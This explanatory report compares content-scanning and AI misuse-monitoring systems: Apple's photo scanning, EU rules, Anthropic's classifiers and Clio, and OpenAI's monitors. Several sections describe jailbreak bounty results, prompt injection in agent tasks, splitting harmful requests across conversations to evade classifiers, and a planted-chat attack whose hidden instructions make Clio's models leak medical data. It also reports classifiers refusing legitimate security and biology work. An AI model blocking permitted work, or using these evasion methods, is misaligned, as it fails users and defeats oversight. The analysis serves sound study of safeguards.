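| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | about 2% |

At Apple's assumed rate of one false match per million photos, a library would need almost six million photos before its chance of being wrongly flagged reached one in a trillion. That chance rises steeply if false matches are more common. At one false match per 1,000 photos, Apple would wrongly flag about one in fifty libraries of 20,000 photos.

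Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that the hash might perform differently on different kinds of image. This matters because people often take many photos of the same thing. Forty photos of one sleeping baby have nearly the same hash, so if one matches the list by accident, the others may well match too, and the chance of 30 accidental matches is much closer to the chance of one.

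### Look-alike images

The accidental match rate doesn't account for people who make false matches on purpose. An early version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14, and outsiders reverse-engineered it within about two weeks of the announcement. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made innocent-looking pictures with the same hash as a chosen target and released a tool for making more. An attacker who knew the hash of one listed image could send a victim 30 such pictures, and each would almost certainly match.

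Apple had two safeguards against this. Its second hash would run only on its servers, where attackers couldn't study it, and the human reviewer would see that the pictures were harmless. They seem adequate to protect the victim from a police report, though an Apple employee would have looked at low-resolution copies of the attacker's pictures. They are weaker against protesters, who could use the tool to overwhelm the reviewers with false matches.

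Missed images are the harder problem. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and co-workers in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of images evade perceptual hashing. Loosening the match enough to catch the altered copies would flag too many pictures for people to review. A collector could also switch off iCloud Photos, and Apple's system would then scan nothing. Apple published no estimate of what share of known images its system would catch, and the plan would probably have caught mainly careless people.

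### Who controls the list

The most damaging objection was that the system could match photos against any list of images, not just known abuse images. Eric Rescorla pointed out on the blog Educated Guesswork that it could find everyone who had saved a copy of a particular digital artwork if Apple put the artwork on the list. A government could ask Apple to add protest photographs.

Abelson and colleagues, including Carmela Troncoso, who worked on the contact-tracing protocol DP-3T, argued that only policy would keep the scanning from being extended to other material. The list has to stay secret because the images are illegal, so the public can't inspect what the phones search for. The researchers cited the precedent of Green Dam, software that China required on new PCs from 2009. It was supposed to filter pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to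 the authorities.

Apple's replies were partly technical:

- An image would need to be in the databases of organisations under two governments, so no single state could add one.
- Every phone would carry the same list, and users could compare its fingerprint with one that Apple published, so Apple could not give a dissident a special list.
- Outside auditors could check that the list contained only the overlap between the organisations' databases.
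- Reviewers would report nothing except child abuse images, so a planted photo would have no effect unless someone also coerced the reviewers.

Apple added that it would refuse any request to widen the list.

The critics answered that two governments can collude, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted matching lists. They doubted Apple's promise to refuse such demands because it had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company and had removed an opposition voting app in Russia. Apple could also lower the threshold of 30 matches or extend the scan to photos not bound for iCloud.

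A company that scans on its own servers can widen its list just as easily, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Apple's plan also revealed less than server scanning does. But a later order could reach more through a scanner on the phone, which could search everything on the device after a software update, whereas a server can search only what people upload. The dispute was therefore largely about whether to compare Apple's system with ordinary cloud scanning or with a phone that doesn't scan at all.

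Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and ended the plan on 7 December 2022, according to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). On the same day, Apple announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, with the keys held only on the user's own devices. When a child safety group pressed Apple to revive the plan in 2023, the company replied, as critics of the plan had argued, that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

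### How accurate scanning is in Europe

Europe has the best public figures on scanning in practice. Since 2021, a temporary law has let messaging and email providers voluntarily search for child abuse material if they report on it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives error ratios for 2023 and 2024, meaning the share of flagged items that turned out to be wrongly flagged (one minus precision).

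| Provider | What it detected | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | How it counted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Known images, by hash | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | All methods together | 0.32% | 0.12% | Decisions reversed after users complained |
| Yubo, a social app for young people | New material and grooming | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |

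Users appealed about 76,900 of Meta's decisions in 2024 and won about 1,800 of those appeals. That figure surely understates Meta's errors, since it leaves out wrong decisions that nobody appealed. Google's count is more trustworthy because people checked the flags.

Matching known images is thus very precise, which is necessary because abuse material is so rare. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. Yubo's much higher ratio comes from detecting material that nobody had listed before, although the gap may partly reflect that Yubo and Google count differently.

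None of the companies reported how much abuse material they missed. A correct match does not always lead to an investigation. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, though several reports can belong to one case. Sweden told the Commission that some reported material is not criminal under Swedish law. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

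NCMEC's EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the drop partly to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which prevents providers from reading the messages they carry.

### The EU rules in December 2026

The EU's temporary law lapsed on 3 April 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that the member states adopted a replacement on 23 July. It runs until 3 April 2028, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. At Parliament's insistence, the replacement excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. France voted for it but complained that the exclusion was too broad.

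Negotiations on a permanent law, which opponents call Chat Control, have gone on since the Commission proposed one in 2022. The original text would also have covered encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally left them out, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Negotiators still disagree about whom providers may scan and for what. At least nine governments want to let providers search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific suspects, with prior approval, and only for known material.

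*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on the device before encryption, the approach Apple abandoned. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary law continues to apply.

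### What an AI service could borrow

An AI provider could adopt the threshold. It would encrypt the stored copy of each conversation that a classifier flagged and attach a share of the account's key, so that staff could read none of the copies until the account had, say, ten flags. If the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, a user with 1,000 innocent conversations would get one false flag on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Without a threshold, staff could read at least one conversation from most such users.

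False flags are not independent here either, even without an attacker, because a security researcher's work resembles misuse every day. If the classifier flags 2% of the researcher's conversations, 1,000 conversations will produce about 20 flags, and the account will almost certainly cross the threshold. A threshold is also better at catching image collectors, who tend to have many images, than someone who needs only one dangerous answer. A provider would probably have to exempt the most serious categories from it.

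In Apple's design, the phone split the key and kept it from Apple. An AI provider that received every prompt in readable form and split the key itself could keep a copy of the key, so the threshold would protect users only if the provider kept its promise not to. To avoid this, the key would have to be split in the customer's software or in hardware that the provider can't read.

In AI services, matching against a list works only for known files, such as known abuse images that users upload to a chatbot. OpenAI may keep these flagged images even under a zero-retention contract. Matching fails for pictures that a model has just generated and for most other misuse, which is new text. Lists of words are also a poor way to find misuse in text. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search messages. They expected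 that scanning everyone's phones with it would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. To find new text that asks for something harmful, a provider needs a classifier that judges meaning, and Yubo's error ratios are a better guide to how such a classifier performs than Google's.

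## Screening each request: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic starts from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and trains classifiers to judge text by its meaning. The classifiers check each request to Anthropic's most capable models and each reply, and they can cut off a reply before the user has received all of it. The check itself doesn't require storing the text or having a person read it.

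*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which focused on stopping people without scientific training from using an AI model to learn how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Novices can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and they need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step. The researchers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer almost every forbidden question in a field.

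### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic builds a classifier in four steps:

1. Staff write the constitution in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the allowed half includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden half includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model that has had no training in refusing writes requests that cover both halves, and then answers them.
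3. Other models vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. One model also invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds harmless text and trains a language model to tell the two kinds apart.

To cover a new danger, staff edit the list and repeat the other steps. The allowed half of the list matters as much as the forbidden half, because a classifier trained on few innocent chemistry questions blocks too many of them.

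The harmless text came from outside contractors, so a provider can build such a detector without using its customers' chats. But the provider has to run the detector on those chats to find out how often it errs in practice. The researchers measured wrong refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### Checking the prompt and the reply

The input classifier scores the whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier has a harder job, because users see a reply word by word as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. During training, the researchers minimised this quantity:

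L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_next is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next word badly, and λ sets its weight.

If pₜ passes a threshold, the model stops writing. One high estimate among hundreds is enough to block a reply, and the decision is final. The researchers therefore gradually changed the training to penalise the highest estimate so far instead of each estimate separately.

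### What 4,720 hours of attacks showed

Anthropic invited 405 attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

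This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content, this time for chemical weapons only. These raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model blocked more than 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

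These figures describe different versions of the system. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused nearly half of all traffic. The version with few wrong refusals was tested only against machine-generated attacks in one field. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the errors were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic in general.

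A filter that sometimes fails can still stop a novice. Based on their most successful attacker, Sharma and colleagues assumed that a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each question. Someone who needed ten such answers would then get them all about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). They offered this model as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent, but a technique that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

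### A cheap check first

Testers have since got past both the first system and an intermediate version of its successor, but only with considerable effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three stages.

They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a sentence that looks harmless alone may be harmful as the answer to a particular question. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

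To save money, they then put a smaller classifier in front of the stronger one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes on about 10% of them. Only the stronger classifier can refuse, so the small one can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone itself.

In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, this costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers put the cost of a probe at 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe's training also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time,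 so that one odd word doesn't set it off. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a separate classifier somewhat reduces the risk that both checks make the same mistakes, because the probe uses the model's internal state and the classifier uses the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on attacks, so it may not hold for false alarms on innocent requests. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

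The researchers paid people to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got more than five answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
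| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the older system's overhead was near the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed for an answer.

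The gain in security is less certain. The final system was breached once in about 1,736 hours of attacks, but there were too few breaches to rank the three newer designs. Together they allowed 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate, so they are probably more secure. The comparison is rough because the rewards, questions and guarded models changed between rounds.

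Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop seems to have come from better training and calibration rather than the new architecture, because their own run of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, nearly all innocent. No team could investigate that many suspects every day, but an automatic refusal needs no investigation, so a provider can tolerate much lower precision from a screen than from a system that reports people.

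### A benchmark from outside the companies

Anthropic staff wrote both papers. Three Oxford researchers, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), tested 17 arrangements of other language models as monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They did not test Anthropic's classifiers, but their results are relevant to any system of this kind.

They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. In some, the user has a harmful goal and splits it into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In others, the user is honest and the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email. In this second attack, called prompt injection, the user is the victim and would want the provider to notice. The remaining transcripts are harmless or show the agent refusing.

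The researchers measured each monitor's recall with the threshold set so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They also checked whether its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent achieved the user's or attacker's goal.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up harm: caught | Split-up harm: caught in time | Injection: caught | Injection: caught in time |
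|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| The whole conversation, for what the agent is doing | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step has quoted | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Monitors that judged the agent's actions in light of the whole conversation did best overall. The monitor that looked for harmful intent did well on harmful tasks split into parts, but it has no result for prompt injection because its false positive rate there never fell below 63%. When an instruction is hidden in an email, a monitor can't detect it from the user's innocent request.

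When harm was split into smaller steps, even the best monitor raised its first flag at the right time in only half of the cases. Most of the other flags came too early, on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A provider that only wants to prevent damage might prefer an early flag to a late one. But it would then stop people for what they seemed about to do, and many honest users look the same at that stage.

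Monitors also raised false alarms. Most of the models flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. They were responding to how bad the request sounded, even though the agent had not carried it out.

All these figures are probably optimistic. One language model wrote nearly all the transcripts, and language models also labelled where the harm began in the split-up cases. Nobody in the main experiments tried to fool the monitors. Most importantly, a threshold that flags one harmless transcript in ten is far too loose for a commercial service. Anthropic's figure for refused requests is 200 times lower, and at that level these monitors would catch less.

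### Why split-up harm passes a check of each request

In the benchmark, the monitor that saw one message at a time had the lowest recall for harm split across several requests. Better training would not fully fix this, because a classifier can only score what it receives. If thousands of honest people ask the same question for ordinary reasons, the right decision is to answer it, whoever is asking.

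Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning serious harm, and each question in the plan is three times as likely to come from that person as from anyone else. One such question raises the odds of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. A classifier that refused at those odds would turn away about 33,000 innocent people for each guilty one. If the person asks each question in a new conversation, the classifier starts again from 1 in 100,000 every time, so it can't combine the evidence from separate questions.

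A system that tracked requests across an account could combine the evidence from each one. Twelve such questions would multiply the odds of misuse by 3¹², or about 531,000, making misuse about five times as likely as innocent use. This assumes that the questions are independent, but a chemistry student's questions are also related to each other, so in practice the odds would rise much less.

An exchange classifier scores each reply together with everything before it in the conversation, so it can connect requests within a single conversation but not across separate conversations, accounts, or services run by different companies.

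### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers screening every request. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. For some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic blocked the answer altogether.

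Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to separate:

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
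| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

By refusing high-risk dual-use requests, Anthropic knowingly blocked some of the daily work of security professionals. Complaints followed at once, and Fortune (2026) reported criticism from prominent figures in AI. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards overly broad.

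According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Even professionals couldn't readily tell which model was answering. Users who don't know that a weaker model wrote an answer can't judge how far to trust it.

On 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to notify users whenever it blocked a request to Fable 5 and sent it to Opus 4.8.

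The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in its own tests that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The tighter filter therefore probably prevented little harm, and it inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

Biology had the widest safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Staff then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. By August these changes had cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional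 biologists can't do their research with Fable 5.

### Astra's layers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of defence: the model refuses harmful requests, classifiers check the traffic, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards. Some of the classifiers work on activations, like Anthropic's probe. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives no figure for how much of the remaining 8.5% the other layers stop.

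Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and the monitoring of those accounts takes in more context, including other conversations. This helps catch some harm that is split across requests, but it means that a person's past requests affect the answers they get now, so the screening has become cross-session monitoring. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it tells these users that they are treated differently.

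Another monitor checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that it runs whenever outside customers' requests involve tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions, even when the customer is not under suspicion. OpenAI warns that the monitor may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

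### Anthropic stops general releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. That delay has more to do with alignment and protecting the model from theft.

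The pause reverses the choice Anthropic defended in August, when it argued that a very broad classifier let it release Fable 5 at once instead of making users wait weeks or months for a precise one. For its next models, Anthropic has decided to wait. Blocking a whole field makes up for an imprecise classifier only while enough useful work remains outside that field, and the field grows as models become more capable.

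### Who pays for the errors

Screening adds little to what a provider already collects. With the probe, about 94.5% of exchanges never go to a second model. But every request is still inspected, and Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A provider can discard the text but doesn't have to. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and some evaluators withheld confidential test prompts for that reason.

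Wrongly flagging a request usually does less harm than wrongly accusing a user, because the user gets a weaker answer and keeps the account. But these errors repeatedly affect the same biologists and security testers.

The list of categories can also grow. Apple's critics feared this would happen to its list of images, and a classifier is even easier to extend, because staff only have to write new rules. By August, Anthropic had added classifiers for the development of advanced language models and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The distillation classifier presumably protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Users can at least read the published categories, whereas Apple's list had to stay secret.

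Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to reduce wrong refusals by loosening the filters for approved professionals. A biologist who wants the full model would then have to show the company who they are and what they work on.

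## Studying use in aggregate: Anthropic's Clio

A classifier that scores one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag twenty accounts run by the same person if each asks for a harmless list of keywords. Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. The system sorts a large sample of conversations by subject and shows analysts a description of each group instead of the conversations.

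### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. The largest sample in the paper had about 2.3 million.
2. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. The researchers call the answers facets. The model has instructions to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
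3. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
5. A larger model reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
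6. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

For example, one person in a public set of chats asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio put the request in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". An analyst would see the cluster's name and size, but not the request. The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

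Clio protects privacy in four ways. It instructs the model that writes the facets to omit private details, and gives the same instruction to the model that writes the cluster descriptions. It also drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a cluster of one person's chats about a rare disease could reveal that person's medical history. A model called the auditor then rates each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

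### How Anthropic tested it

The researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful chats, its accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing harmful text, which lowered the quality of the test chats, and partly to overlap between the harmful subjects. When people checked real clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong where Clio had put them.

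To test privacy, the researchers ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the facets, and in none of the cluster descriptions.

This result depends on the accuracy of the auditor, which judged 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. The researchers made the unsafe examples by adding invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, to harmless descriptions. A model that detects an added name may still miss a description that identifies someone by a combination of age, sex and illness.

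### Spam networks and misjudged Dungeons & Dragons

Clio's clearest success was against coordinated abuse. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post about the system, the company found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines in late September 2024. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated and removed the accounts. Clio also exposed a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these groups varied their wording enough to evade a search for identical text, but Clio could still detect them because it clusters conversations by meaning.

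Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought surprises were likely, such as after it first let Claude operate a computer and in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

Clio also helps Anthropic find errors in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the existing safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters where they disagreed were possible errors:

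- The classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers' requests for help with a CV, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.
- The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play.

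The comparison assumes that Claude's ratings are correct. On a sample of 200 conversations, their correlation with people's ratings was 0.84, so they are a reasonable but imperfect guide.

Correcting classifiers may be the best use of aggregate analysis in safety work, because a provider can fix one that misclassifies CVs without knowing whose CVs they were. With fewer wrong flags, Anthropic also keeps fewer harmless conversations.

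### The version that can identify accounts

Anthropic caught the spam network with a version of Clio that does not keep users anonymous. Tamkin and colleagues explain that, for safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says only a small number of authorised staff can see its results.

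| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Automatic privacy check | Yes | No |
| Staff can trace a cluster to accounts | No | Yes |
| Conversations covered | Consumer chats | Consumer chats and some API traffic |

Both versions exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. In the safety version, staff who find a suspicious cluster may then read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged for breaking the rules. This makes it a form of cross-session monitoring. The privacy tests covered the research version, so they provide no evidence about the safety version.

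Clio could easily group an honest marketing firm with a spam network. At the time of the 2024 paper, Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster, so a person had to tell the two apart. That protects the firm's account, but may require someone to look at its chats.

### Outside researchers and an outside audit

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it for published studies of work, education and emotional support. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose their own research questions. Each team received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026 but did not see any of the conversations.

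Some clusters described misuse. Anthropic shared most of these with the teams and published them, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It also gives its safety staff aggregate results that show misuse.

These clusters are a poor measure of how much misuse there is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate harm, because the prompts ask for specific descriptions of harmful behaviour and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A research question that requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation will produce one for every conversation. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

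Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify a user. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its distinctive wording had survived in the cluster's description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. This will protect users better, but it will also hide more small groups, including criminal ones.

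*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) discusses similar systems at other companies. OpenAI's system removes personal details, sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Microsoft's summarises and clusters health conversations.

### An attack with planted chats

Annamalai and colleagues also showed how an outsider might extract private information from a system like Clio. They imagined an attacker who knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's medical history.

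Suppose Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker opens some accounts and plants 49 chats that resemble the one the target probably had. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description; otherwise, Clio drops the cluster. The minimum size is meant to hide the target, but here it guarantees that any published cluster contains a chat the attacker didn't write. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to include the target's medical history in the description.

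The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real chats from a public dataset and 100 invented patients. With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the patient's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based only on age, sex and symptom. A more cautious attacker, who guessed only when a description clearly matched, named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time.

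Larger samples made the attack harder. An attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease for 26% of patients from a sample of 1,000 chats, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000. Across four families of models, the auditor passed all 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score because they contained no names.

Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical. It announces the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker does not know when to plant them, and the chats have to get through random sampling and human review. If Clio sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need about 49,000 planted chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, and people they know, may learn a study's design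 in advance, and that criminals already send AI services huge numbers of automated requests.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about today's risk to an ordinary user. But the auditor's failure matters even if nobody ever plants a chat, because it means Anthropic's own privacy test could have missed leaks of this kind.

### Differential privacy and Urania

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on nobody finding a clever way around the rules. Differential privacy instead gives a guarantee that anyone can prove mathematically. Let M be a method that takes a dataset and publishes a result with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results:

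Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can therefore raise the chance of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A small ε means strong privacy. For example, if 411 people asked about a subject, the provider adds random noise to the count, typically about 1/ε in size, and might publish 413 or 410. A reader can't tell whether a particular person was among the 411. The guarantee holds for every possible dataset, so it applies even if an attacker wrote all the other records.

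Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's free-text descriptions. Google researchers then built a system that has one. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, kept Clio's general design but added noise wherever private information could pass through:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and another turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
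2. A differentially private version of k-means publishes only the centres of the clusters.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
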